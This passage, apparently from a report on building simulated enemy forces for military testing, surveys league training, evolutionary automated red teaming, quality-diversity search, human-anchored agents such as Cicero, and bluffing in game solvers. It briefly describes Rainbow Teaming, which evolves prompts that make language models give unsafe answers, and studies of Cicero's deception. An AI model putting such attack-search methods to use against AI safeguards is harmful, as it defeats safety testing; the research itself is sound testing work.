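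Sun and Tan found that an agent's win rate can depend heavily on its aircraft and flight controller. They trained one agent only in a simulated F-16 and tested it in 960 one-on-one fights per aircraft against a fixed rule-based opponent. It won 53% of fights in the F-16 and an average of 45.5% in four aircraft it had never flown. When all the aircraft used the F-16's flight controller, the average for those four fell to 13%, and the F-22's win rate fell from 80% to zero. A red force can therefore fail because of its autopilot rather than its tactics. Training in all five aircraft raised the overall average from 47% to 55%. All these tests used the same opponent, and Sun and Tan leave self-play to future work.

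Holding some opponents out of training gives a better test of an agent's generality. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) holds out six. It chooses most league opponents with the x(1 − x) weight, which favors evenly matched past players, but chooses 10% at random so that none disappears from practice.

Simulator speed also limits training. BVR Sim runs about 260 steps a second in a one-on-one fight, roughly 100 times faster than real time. At that rate, a single copy would take about 89 days to produce the 2 billion steps between two saved versions of an AlphaStar main agent. An air-combat league may require far fewer steps, but training at close to AlphaStar's scale would require many simulators running in parallel.

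### Tactics that a league does not reach

A league can miss a good tactic even if the simulator allows it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. When it first tries aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more often, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. Learning to use aircraft well would take thousands of correct steps before the first reward. Exploiters give the other agents different opponents, but they too learn by small improvements from a starting policy. AlphaStar's agents had many human strategies to start from, whereas a red force that starts from one scripted expert may never learn to fight very differently from that expert.

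Limiting how fast red can act may even help it find new tactics. When Vinyals and colleagues removed AlphaStar's limit on actions per minute, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392. They suggest that the agent may have refined its control of individual units instead of learning new strategies.

AlphaStar's tactics only partly overlapped with human ones. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made him wonder how much of the game professionals had really explored. Yet people could still beat it with the cannon rush. Vinyals and colleagues had anticipated this tactic and included a cannon rush among 17 hand-picked strategies held back for testing. The main agents did better against this group as training went on, but their test opponents were agents trained to follow each strategy, which may have played it less skilfully than a person would.

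Testers can look for similar gaps in a military league. They could train a defender until no member of the league beats it, then have experienced officers attack it repeatedly in the same simulator. If the officers win, the league's agents either never tried the winning tactic or tried it and probably carried it out badly. In the second case, testers could add an exploiter trained specifically on that tactic.

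## What does evolutionary search add?

An AlphaStar exploiter improves a neural network in small steps over billions of moves. Evolutionary search needs only a list of numbers that describes an attack and a score for how well the attack did. Analysts can therefore use it with almost any combat model and vary whole plans, such as routes and launch times, instead of single moves. Military researchers were using it this way more than 15 years before the AlphaDogfight Trials. Their searches quickly found gaps in defensive plans, but each tended to settle on one kind of attack. Quality-diversity search, developed later, addresses this by keeping the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour.

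### From data farming to automated red teaming

The US Marine Corps began Project Albert in 1998 to study problems that conventional military analysis handled badly, such as the effects of trust and cohesion, or battles in which a small change leads to a completely different result. As Forsyth, Horne and Upton explain in *Marine Corps Applications of Data Farming* (2005), a military expert and a modeller would work together to build a deliberately simple model of a battle, called a distillation, in hours or days. They then ran it a huge number of times on supercomputers in Hawaii while varying its settings, a method they called data farming.

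The project took a special interest in rare results. If red won 999 simulated battles out of 1,000, the one that blue won might teach more than all the others, because it could reveal what blue had to do to win. (A freak result may also come from a bug, so it deserves the checks for simulator artifacts before anyone plans around it.)

At a workshop in Stockholm in 2005, two teams led by Marine staff used these tools to plan the capture of an airport. In two working days, each team developed 12 courses of action, which are plans stating who does what, where and when. Marine staff would normally prepare two or three in that time and test them against only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans. Forsyth and colleagues point out that staff usually decide which enemy plans those are before any wargaming. The simulations let the teams consider far more enemy plans, but people still had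 to write each one.

The teams in Stockholm used MANA (Map Aware Non-uniform Automata), a combat model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency. Soldiers, vehicles or boats in MANA move around a map according to numerical weights, typically from −100 to 100. A weight of −90 for enemies makes a boat steer well clear of them, and a positive weight for friends makes boats bunch together. Real crews are far more complicated, but a whole force fits into a few dozen numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm can search for better ones as follows:

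1. Write red's behaviour as a list of numbers, and generate a population of random lists.
2. Run the simulation several times for each list, since chance affects every battle.
3. Score each list, for example by the damage to blue minus red's own losses.
4. Choose parents, favouring lists with high scores.
5. Make new lists by mixing the parents' numbers (crossover) and changing a few at random (mutation).
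6. Return to step 2 with the new population.

If blue's plan stays fixed, this loop is another way to look for a best response to it.

In *Breaking Blue* (2004), Upton, Johnson and McDonald reported an early test of the idea against guards protecting a fixed structure. Over 25 generations of 80 candidate red forces each, they simulated every candidate 50 times, for a total of 100,000 simulations. DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation in Singapore, built a software framework around the same loop. Choo, Chua and Tay of DSO described it in 2007 as automated red teaming. Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues credit them with the name in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* (2010).

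Hussein Abbass and others at the Australian Defence Force Academy worked on the same problem under the name computational red teaming. In *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming*, a report for Australia's defence science organisation, Wheeler (2012) traces the term to a 2006 paper by Yang, Abbass and Sarker. The field includes more than evolved enemies. Wheeler defines it as the science of providing analytic tools that improve red teaming, and the tools need not involve a computer. Abbass's later book, *Computational Red Teaming*, draws examples from job interviews, air traffic control and cyber operations.

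Wheeler argues that computers can examine far more possibilities than people can and do not share human biases. He calls a computer "entirely objective, within the scope of its original programming". People set that scope when they choose which numbers describe red and what counts as success, and in the published experiments these choices strongly affect the result.

### What the evolved attackers did

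In one of the early DSO experiments, Lee and Ang (*Team 7*, 2006) simulated a blue company of armoured vehicles clearing a road through a built-up area. Red waited in ambush with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and soldiers with rocket-propelled grenades. For each of three versions of the blue company, they searched over 21 numbers that described the behaviour of red's tanks and fighting vehicles, and red did better every time.

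| Blue company | Blue losses, original red | Blue losses, evolved red | Red losses, original red | Red losses, evolved red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tanks | 28.6% | 35.5% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Balanced | 52.0% | 65.2% | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| Mostly long-range indirect-fire weapons | 62.9% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with tactics. One of the 21 numbers was the stealth of the fighting vehicles in the ambush, which could go up to 99, with 100 meaning invisible. The best red forces had average values between 92 and 97. Lee and Ang mention no penalty for raising stealth, so the search was almost certain to raise it, but a real commander cannot simply make a large armoured vehicle almost undetectable. Decraene and colleagues later built software that lets users attach penalties to such settings. A more useful result is that the tanks in red's reinforcements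 did best when they spread out, whichever company they faced. That is sensible advice against an enemy with supporting fire, though a tank officer could have given it without a computer search.

Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, took a scenario from DSO in which three patrol boats guard a stretch of coast. Unarmed red boats try to slip past them and land. The score for a red force was

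score = s · n² − c + n

where *n* is the number of red boats, *s* is the share of simulations in which at least one boat reached land, and *c* is the average number of boats lost. Each search tried 20 red forces in each of 50 generations and simulated each force 20 times. This took less than 17 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

The evolved forces landed at least one boat in 95% to 98% of simulations. Forces of two boats went around the patrols and avoided contact. In forces of three, one boat distracted the patrols while the other two got through. The model had no built-in decoy tactic, only weights for attraction and repulsion. However, the score favored decoys. With three boats, a certain landing added 9 points and a lost boat subtracted only 1, so the researchers had in effect decided in advance that red would sacrifice a crew to get a boat ashore.

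The red boats were also faster. The search could set their speed and always set it to the maximum of 100, whereas the blue boats patrolled at 60 and gave chase at 80. Ranjeet and colleagues then evolved blue against the two-boat attack, and red's success rate fell from 95% to 32%. Blue's boats had become more aggressive and kept further apart, but their chase speed had also risen from 80 to 100. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, and a real navy couldn't get the 25% increase in speed by changing its plan.

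Ranjeet and colleagues warn that the new blue plan might fail against other attacks, since they had optimised it against only one. The usual answer is coevolution, in which both sides evolve. Decraene and colleagues say that coevolution produces plans that work against a wider range of attacks, but only moderately well against each. In *Red teaming with coevolution*, Hingston and Preuss propose an algorithm that evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies to them. This seems well suited to testing, because a planner would see both a promising defence and its most worrying known weakness.

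Decraene and colleagues were clearly surprised by the result of their experiment, in which five red boats attacked ten anchored merchant ships guarded by seven patrol vessels. The map measured 100 by 50 nautical miles. The search could vary the boats' behaviour and routes, including how many times each boat changed course. Its two goals were to hit as many merchant ships and lose as few boats as possible. There were about 10²⁸ possible red forces. Each of the six runs tried 20,000 of them and simulated each one 30 times.

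The researchers had expected complicated plans, perhaps with some boats luring the patrols away while others attacked. Yet of the 139 best plans, 137 used routes with a single turning point. The team concluded that the model itself was responsible, because the anchorage was so small that five boats could cover it without complicated routes. An earlier study of the same scenario had found routes with three turning points to be best, but this too may have come from the model. Its simulations stopped after 250 time steps, possibly before a boat could reach a fourth turning point. (Decraene and colleagues allowed 2,000.)

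To test their explanation, the researchers enlarged the anchorage, doubled the number of merchant ships to 20, sped up the patrols and left red with only one boat. This time, 43 of the 46 best plans had at least two turning points. A boat with five turning points passed through gaps between the patrols, hit 9.3 ships on average and survived in 80% of simulations. Results like this make automated red teaming worthwhile, because a naval officer can look at the route on a chart, see the gaps and decide whether a real patrol would leave them open.

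### Why a search for victory returns copies

Decraene and colleagues kept every plan that no other plan beat on both goals. These 139 plans varied in how much risk red took, but hardly at all in the number of turns. In one cautious plan, three of the five boats avoided the anchorage, which makes sense only because the score rewarded red for every boat that survived. A defender who trained against all 139 plans might still have faced only a narrow range of attacks.

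This narrowing follows from how selection works. Suppose 1% of a population uses a slightly better attack, which leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others. If we ignore chance and mutation, its share grows to 54% after 50 generations and 99% after 100. A slightly better attack can therefore replace the others, which may exploit quite different weaknesses in blue. In most of the searches by Ranjeet and colleagues, scores stopped improving within 20 generations. In 2004, Upton and colleagues had already listed the difficulty of generating diverse solutions as a problem.

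An ordinary search can also miss a good attack because the first steps towards it make red perform worse, as with the AlphaStar agent that gives up on aircraft. Researchers call such problems deceptive because choosing changes that raise the score leads the search away from the best solution.

Novelty search deals with deception by ignoring the score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that the user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm then tries to produce as many different behaviours as possible. A common measure of the novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours so far:

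novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, yᵢ)

A raid from four directions would be very novel if every earlier raid had come from one or two. Highly novel behaviours become the parents of the next generation, and the search stops when one of them happens to solve the problem. On deceptive problems, this can work better than searching for success directly. But unusual raids are mostly useless. Drones arriving one at a time over three hours would be highly novel but probably easy to shoot down. Mouret and Clune also say that novelty search works poorly when there are very many possible behaviours, since it can keep finding new ones without ever finding a good one.

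### MAP-Elites, worked on a drone raid

Quality-diversity search rewards both variety and success. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) does this by keeping the best solution found so far in each category, so solutions compete only with others of the same kind.

Suppose testers want a varied set of raids by 20 drones against one air defence system. They score a raid by the average damage it does. They also choose two features for sorting raids, the number of directions from which the drones approach and the time between the first and last arrivals. With four possible numbers of directions and three ranges of time, there are 12 cells. The search then works like this:

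1. Generate some random raids and simulate each one several times. Measure its damage, its number of directions and its spread of arrival times.
2. Put each raid in the cell that matches its features. If two raids belong in the same cell, keep only the one that does more damage.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its raid and change the copy slightly, for example by moving a launch point or delaying some of the drones.
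4. Simulate the new raid and measure its damage and features.
5. If its cell is empty or holds a less damaging raid, store the new one there. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Return to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

The mutation in step 3 changes the raid's instructions, and the simulation has to run before anyone knows the new raid's features and which cell it belongs in. For example, a drone raid might come from the north, arrive within 30 seconds and do 24% damage. A mutation sends five of the drones around to the south, where they arrive 70 seconds late, and damage falls to 15%. An ordinary search would probably drop this raid, but MAP-Elites stores it because no earlier raid came from two directions with that spread of arrival times. A later mutation launches the southern drones first, so that they draw the weapons away before the main attack, and damage rises to 41%. The new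 raid belongs in the same cell as the 15% version, so it replaces it.

After many thousands of simulations, the archive might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Within 30 seconds | 30 seconds to 2 minutes | More than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 30% | 22% | 15% |
| Two directions | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| Three directions | 44% | 26% | 12% |
| Four directions | Empty | 24% | 9% |

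A search for victory alone would aim for the raid with 44% damage. The archive also contains the decoy raid, which does almost as much damage in a different way and may need a different remedy. And it shows testers where the defence is strong, since none of the raids lasting more than two minutes did much damage. But that conclusion depends on how thorough the search was, because an undiscovered raid in any of those cells might do more damage.

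The empty cell is also ambiguous. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because the search failed to find a solution or because none exists. Here, there may be none if red cannot coordinate drones from four directions that closely. Testers could ask an expert to write a raid for that cell by hand and see what happens.

Mouret and Clune report that the best solution MAP-Elites finds is often better than the one ordinary search finds, because a weak solution in one cell can lead to a strong one in another. They described these experiments as preliminary and said they would redo them. The method can require much more computation as the number of features grows. Five features with ten values each would give 100,000 cells, and every candidate raid needs several simulations.

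### MADRID and the football team

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested a learned agent much as a military tester might. Their method, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to search for situations in which an agent makes mistakes. The agent was TiZero, the best available player of the full 11-a-side game in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large network of computers, partly through self-play.

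MADRID evolves starting positions, not opponents. Each candidate is a list of coordinates for the ball and 20 players, since the simulator controls the goalkeepers. The simulated match begins from that position and ends after a goal or 128 time steps. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts positions by which cell the ball is in.

It would be no use to search simply for positions from which TiZero concedes a goal, because some positions are hopeless for any team. MADRID instead scores a position by regret, the difference between the best possible result and TiZero's own. Nobody knows the best possible result, so the researchers replaced TiZero with another policy, R, and measured how much better it did. If V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from that position, with 1 for a goal by A, −1 for a goal by B and 0 for neither, then

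estimated regret = V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

The regret is positive only when R does better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent, so R doesn't need to be a strong player in general. If the ball is rolling into an empty net, both R and TiZero will score and the regret will be zero. The researchers used 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's three built-in bots as reference policies. They kept a separate map of the pitch for each of these 51 policies, so the archive had 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

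The search showed that TiZero was ineffective in some positions close to the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. Weaker policies could do better in such positions, so TiZero's losses were avoidable.

Individual entries in the archive are less certain. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged each regret over only four repetitions, and the outcome of a shot in this simulator depends partly on chance. Suppose that each side has a 20% chance of scoring from some position, whether R or TiZero is playing. The true regret is then zero, but four repetitions would still give a measured regret of 1 or more about 2% of the time. MAP-Elites worsens this problem because a lucky score stays in its cell until a higher one replaces it. The entries in the finished archive therefore need to be replayed with new random numbers, like any other winning tactic.

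Regret would be very useful in tests of air defences because it separates raids that no defence could have stopped from raids that the defence being tested handled badly. For example, a search like MADRID could look for raids in which Palmas's hand-written rule does better than the learned agent, and sort them by direction and timing. The developers would then have a list of the learned agent's avoidable mistakes, each with an example of how to avoid it.

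An enemy must also be able to create the situations that a search finds. MADRID moves players by adding random noise to their coordinates, and some of the resulting positions may never occur in a real match. Similarly, a search that starts simulated drones halfway to their target could put them in positions they would never reach in a real raid. Testers could rule this out by evolving plans that start from red's actual bases, much as Decraene and colleagues confined each boat's starting point to its own area.

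The method also applies outside games. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a varied collection of prompts that make a language model give unsafe or wrong answers. The researchers defined separate features for prompts about safety, question answering and cybersecurity. According to the thesis, Rainbow Teaming has helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

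### Who chooses the categories?

The main objection to using quality-diversity search as a substitute for a creative enemy is that people choose the features. The 12 cells in the drone example guarantee variety only in direction and timing. Suppose the search finds a raid that comes in very low from two directions a minute apart and does 40% damage. It would discard this raid because the decoy raid already in that cell does 41%, even though the two raids exploit different weaknesses. Mouret and Clune present the user's control over the features as an advantage, and it is one for an engineer who wants to compare robots by height and weight. It is a limitation when the search stands in for an enemy, who is most dangerous when he does something the testers did not think to list.

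MADRID's results suggest that features can help to find surprises they don't describe. Its search grouped situations by the position of the ball and had no category for offside errors or own goals. It found both because it had to cover the whole pitch, which brought TiZero into many different situations. Testers might therefore do better with broad, neutral features, such as where the first drone crosses the defended boundary, than with a list of known tactics. Even so, the search keeps a surprise only if it does more damage than everything else in its cell.

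Testers can also run the search several times with different features. Suppose they first sort raids by direction and timing, then by altitude and drone type. If the second search finds failures that the first missed, the first set of features was too narrow. If it finds nothing new, that is mild evidence that the main weaknesses are already known. Or they can sort raids by what happens to blue, such as which weapon runs out of ammunition first or which sensor loses its target. Testers usually know their own system better than the enemy's intentions, so they are more likely to choose these features well.

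A more ambitious reply is to let software learn the features. It could record the flight paths in thousands of raids, train a neural network to summarise each path in a few numbers, and use those numbers to sort new raids. The network might separate raids by a difference that no tester had considered. Learned features have no natural limits or ready-made grid, so they are harder to divide into cells. Researchers are developing versions of the method for such cases, and *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) presents one.

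Even when the features are learned, someone still decides what to record. If the records contain only positions, the network can't distinguish a raid that jams the defenders' radios from one that doesn't. It may also pick up differences that don't matter, such as the effect of the wind on each path. A learned archive is also harder to interpret. Samvelyan and colleagues value their grid partly because each cell has a plain meaning, whereas a cell in a learned archive is a range of unexplained numbers. An officer could restore some of the meaning by watching and describing one raid from each region of the archive, which would take a modest amount of time.

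The list of numbers that describes red limits its tactics more strictly than the features do, because no choice of features can produce a tactic that the list cannot represent. Upton and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiments, when changing the settings of fixed agents produced too little variety. They proposed letting evolution change the agents' structure as well. Decraene and colleagues tried a modest version of this by letting the number of turning points vary, and one of the resulting routes took a boat through the gaps in the patrols.

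## How can an opponent be kept close to how people fight?

A search for winning attacks can find many that no commander would order, so its results are a poor guide to how blue will do against a likely enemy. To make red more realistic, developers can train it to copy people, or train it to win but penalise it for departing from what people do.

### Copying people

Imitation learning trains a policy on records of human decisions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each record pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and a neural network learns to predict the action. An early example, from 1989, was ALVINN, a vehicle that learned to steer from sensor readings, according to *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (2022).

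The same paper explains why clones can fail badly. The training method treats the examples as independent, but in a fight each action affects the next situation. A cloned pilot that turns slightly too late may reach a position that no recorded pilot was ever in. With no example to copy, its next action may be worse still.

The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by letting the clone act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the clone reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024) uses a modified version to build a model of a pilot flying agile manoeuvres. Because the method relies on the expert's answers, it works for a friendly pilot but not for an enemy commander.

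Clones also tend to be weaker than the experts they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs that each learned from about 10 million games by players within a narrow range of ratings. The weakest version seems to play better than the people it imitates, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. The strongest version, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games that leave little time to plan. This suggests cloning captures a player's intuition better than their calculation. A red force cloned from good commanders would probably make plausible moves but plan poorly, and blue could beat it without being ready for the commanders themselves.

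### A penalty for unusual behaviour

Jacob and colleagues kept the clone but added a search for better moves. Their method, piKL, uses the clone as an anchor policy, a model of human or doctrinal behaviour from which a learned opponent is penalised for departing. If π is red's policy, τ is the anchor and u(π) is the expected value of playing π, red maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

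D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when red behaves exactly like the anchor, and it grows when red often does things that people rarely do. The number λ sets how much value red must gain to justify a given departure. If Q(a) is the expected value of action *a*, the policy that maximises U is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to how often people choose it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. Suppose red has two tactics, and the better one is worth one unit more. If people use the better tactic 10% of the time, its weight at λ = 1 is 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27, against 0.9 for the other tactic, so red chooses it 0.27 / 1.17 = 23% of the time. At λ = 0.2, its weight is 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and red chooses it 94% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for rarer tactics.

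| How often people use the better tactic | Red's use at λ = 1 | Red's use at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

Red can still choose a rare tactic often if its advantage is large enough. For red to use it half the time, that advantage must be λ · ln((1 − τ) / τ), which is 2.2λ for a tactic people use 10% of the time and 13.8λ for one they use once in a million. But if the anchor gives a tactic zero probability, red will never choose it, however large its advantage.

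In a game, the value of an action also depends on what the other players do. piKL therefore calculates everyone's policy repeatedly, each time valuing actions against the average of the others' earlier policies, until the predictions settle. Jacob and colleagues prove that the final divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the largest possible reward is 1 and λ is 0.1, this limit is 10, which is loose enough for red to always choose an action that people take about once in 22,000 times.

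### What happened in Diplomacy

The main tests of piKL used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and one player's units can support another's, so it is hard to win without allies. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained a model on more than 150,000 human games to imitate how people play the version without messages.

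With λ = 0.1, the piKL agent predicted human orders about as accurately as a clone did, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that clone. With a weaker anchor, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without an anchor and also predicted human orders better. The higher score may depend on players needing allies. A red force that only has to destroy blue gains less from behaving as others expect.

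Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added piKL to self-play. They found that without the penalty, an agent that started as a clone of human play drifted away from it during training. Their agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players as having different values of λ, with some sticking to common moves and others looking harder for good ones. It chose its own moves with a very small λ.

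The team entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rating rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
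| BRBot | Approximate best response to the clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Seven equal players would average 14%. Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people or even than BRBot. The results are clearer for DORA, which plays a two-player version of Diplomacy at a superhuman level but did poorly here. One expert thought that DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness, since it kept playing as if a neighbour would not attack. Commanders can also retaliate even when it does not serve their interests, and a red force trained only against copies of itself may never learn to do so.

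Three experts judged the agents' games without knowing which agent had played. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the most human-like. Two chose Diplodocus-High, which one of them called "A boring human, but a human nonetheless." The third chose Diplodocus-Low but said that some of its moves were stronger than a person would make and would not be expected from a person. These comments fit the idea that a weaker anchor leads to more surprising moves, but the evidence is weak. Each expert saw only seven games per agent, and one thought Diplodocus-Low exceptional while another thought it very weak.

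### Cicero and the limits of passing as human

The full game of Diplomacy lets players negotiate in private. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's agent Cicero, which combined piKL with a language model. The team had records of 125,261 games, including 40,408 with messages.

Cicero used each conversation to adjust its anchor. If England promised to withdraw a fleet, the clone would usually predict a withdrawal, and piKL would then lower the probability of that move if England could gain by breaking its word. Cicero planned its own moves in a similar way, with λ = 0.003, and the language model wrote messages that matched the plan. Filters removed many messages that made no sense or gave away too much.

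Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players had not been told that an AI was in their games. Only one mentioned suspecting that Cicero might be a bot, after a game had ended.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and asked the players to mark lies and say who they thought was an AI. Cicero won nearly every game, but people could reliably identify it, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than they were. The results may differ from the league's partly because these players were asked to look for an AI, which makes one easier to spot. Cicero's designers also suspected that the league's five-minute negotiation periods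 had helped to hide its mistakes.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's strength came mainly from its moves, at least against copies of itself.

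An opponent can move like a human without deceiving as a human would. Cicero's designers made it largely honest, and it still won. A red force built the same way might manoeuvre like a real enemy but never send a false radio message, so the test wouldn't show whether blue could detect one.

### Doctrine, scripts and learned pilots

Designers can also build doctrine into red. The strictest method is to remove forbidden actions from its choices. For example, if red had to follow the US training rules that Falco broke, the software could block any gunshot at an angle of more than 135 degrees. A milder method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever red breaks a rule. Red will then break the rule when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so the designer has to decide how large to make the penalty. Both methods suit precise rules, but a principle such as keeping a reserve is much harder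 to turn into code.

A hybrid opponent uses scripts for some decisions and learning for others. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) tested one in Atlatl, a simple combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each side had six or nine units on a board of 100 hexagons and scored points by damaging enemy units and holding cities. A learned manager chose which area a group of three units would move to, and scripts moved the units there and controlled them in combat. The manager chose again only when all its surviving units had arrived.

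After 10 million training steps, the hybrid averaged 490 points against a fully scripted opponent. The script scored about zero against itself, and agents that learned to control every unit directly averaged −603. The direct learners were still improving when training stopped, so the comparison applies only to this amount of training. The hybrid's average varied from 13 to 692 across five training runs, each with its own set of scenarios.

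Black and Darken trained and tested the hybrid against the same script, apparently in the same scenarios. The result shows that a learned manager can find ways to beat that script, but not that the manager would do well against a different opponent or resemble a human commander. They describe the script's actions as human-like but report no comparison with people.

The scripts also rule out some tactics that might be useful. A moving unit attacks any enemy within range before it continues, so the manager can't learn to hold fire for an ambush or to pull back past an enemy without shooting. Red is easier to understand because its units follow familiar drills, but only the manager's choice of where to send them can be surprising.

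Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected AI pilots to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. The pilots learned to attack, get behind an opponent and flee, and a separate commander policy chose among these behaviours. The pilots trained in another simulator, partly through self-play, and then sent their positions or actions to VR-Forces over a standard network link. People could fly with or against them from a simulated cockpit.

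The agents won 80% of ten-against-ten fights, but their opponents were simulated enemies that chose among the same three behaviours at fixed rates. The agents learned without human data, so the realism in the paper's title comes from the flight physics and the simulator, not from evidence that the agents fly like people. The team plans to record how people behave in the simulator, get feedback from real pilots and add imitation learning. These additions would give the agents something like an anchor, though it would reflect only the pilots who came to the laboratory.

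### Whose habits are in the anchor?

Keeping an opponent close to how people fight is the hardest problem for this approach. Online games produce huge numbers of records, but records of a real enemy's wartime decisions are scarce. Many would also be of little use for imitation, which requires records of what a commander knew as well as what he did. A radar track shows when an enemy aircraft turned, but not what its pilot could see or what orders he had.

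Developers therefore tend to rely on people they can reach, such as the experienced pilots whose knowledge goes into the scripted forces that Strand and colleagues describe. An anchor based on such people may reflect how one's own officers fight, or how they imagine the enemy fights. Blue's designers have probably learned from similar officers, so red and blue could share blind spots while the test still looks realistic to everyone involved. Captured manuals are more direct evidence of how the enemy fights, but the enemy may have changed its methods or bought new weapons since they were written.

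The search can make a missing tactic even harder to find. When choosing a move in Diplomacy, the agent built by Jacob and colleagues considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those its human model rated most likely. It could not choose a good action outside that list at any value of λ. A military agent built the same way would never consider using a new kind of drone if nobody in its records had used one.

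Testers could reserve a small part of the anchor's probability for actions that people have not taken. Spreading 5% evenly over 50 actions would give each at least 0.1%. In the earlier example, red would then choose a clearly better tactic 13% of the time at λ = 0.2. The tactic must still be on the list of actions, and red will also try useless actions more often.

A poor anchor is also hard to detect. In Diplomacy, researchers could check their models against hundreds of human games held back from training. Without a similar set of enemy decisions, testers can't measure how realistic red is or find the right λ. Even a good average score could mislead them, because a model that predicts 99 of 100 decisions correctly can still miss the one surprise attack.

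### Realism against surprise

Testers can use several values of λ instead of one. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of values to represent players of different skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi, while keeping the anchor fixed.

The earlier example of the base shows what such a test might reveal. Blue always guards the south, and intelligence officers expect 80% of attacks to come there, in which case red's attacks would do 0.6 points of damage on average. If their estimate is the anchor and λ = 3, red attacks the unguarded north 40% of the time and does 1.2 points, so a moderate error in the estimate would be enough to double blue's losses. With λ = 1, red attacks the north 83% of the time and does 2.5 points, close to the 3 points of a best response.

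If blue fails even when λ is large, an enemy who fights as expected can beat it. If it fails only when λ is very small, testers should look at which unlikely actions caused the failure. An enemy might avoid those actions because he lacks the equipment, or only because his officers have never been taught to try them. The second reason could disappear after one successful attack.

However, anchoring an opponent to human play doesn't always make it less surprising. Jacob and colleagues note that AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from human play, partly to preserve its variety of strategies. A red force anchored to a wide range of commanders, including unsuccessful and unconventional ones, might surprise blue more often than one trained from scratch.

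## Can game solvers model bluffing and deception?

Anchoring red to human play requires records of human decisions, and records of an enemy's bluffs are especially scarce. Game solvers don't need these records because they compute an equilibrium from the rules of a game. When players have private information, that equilibrium usually includes bluffing. Libratus, a program whose development was led by Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional poker players in 2017. Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that bluffing was "not really programmed in" but came out of the calculation.

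### How often to bluff

A game has hidden information when one player knows something relevant that the other doesn't, such as his own cards or which of his drones carry explosives. In chess, both players see everything, so a perfect player could make the same best move every time. When information is hidden, predictable play reveals it. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* explains that opponents quickly catch on to a poker player who bets only with the best hand. If he bets with every hand, they can call every time. He therefore has to mix bets on strong hands with bluffs unpredictably.

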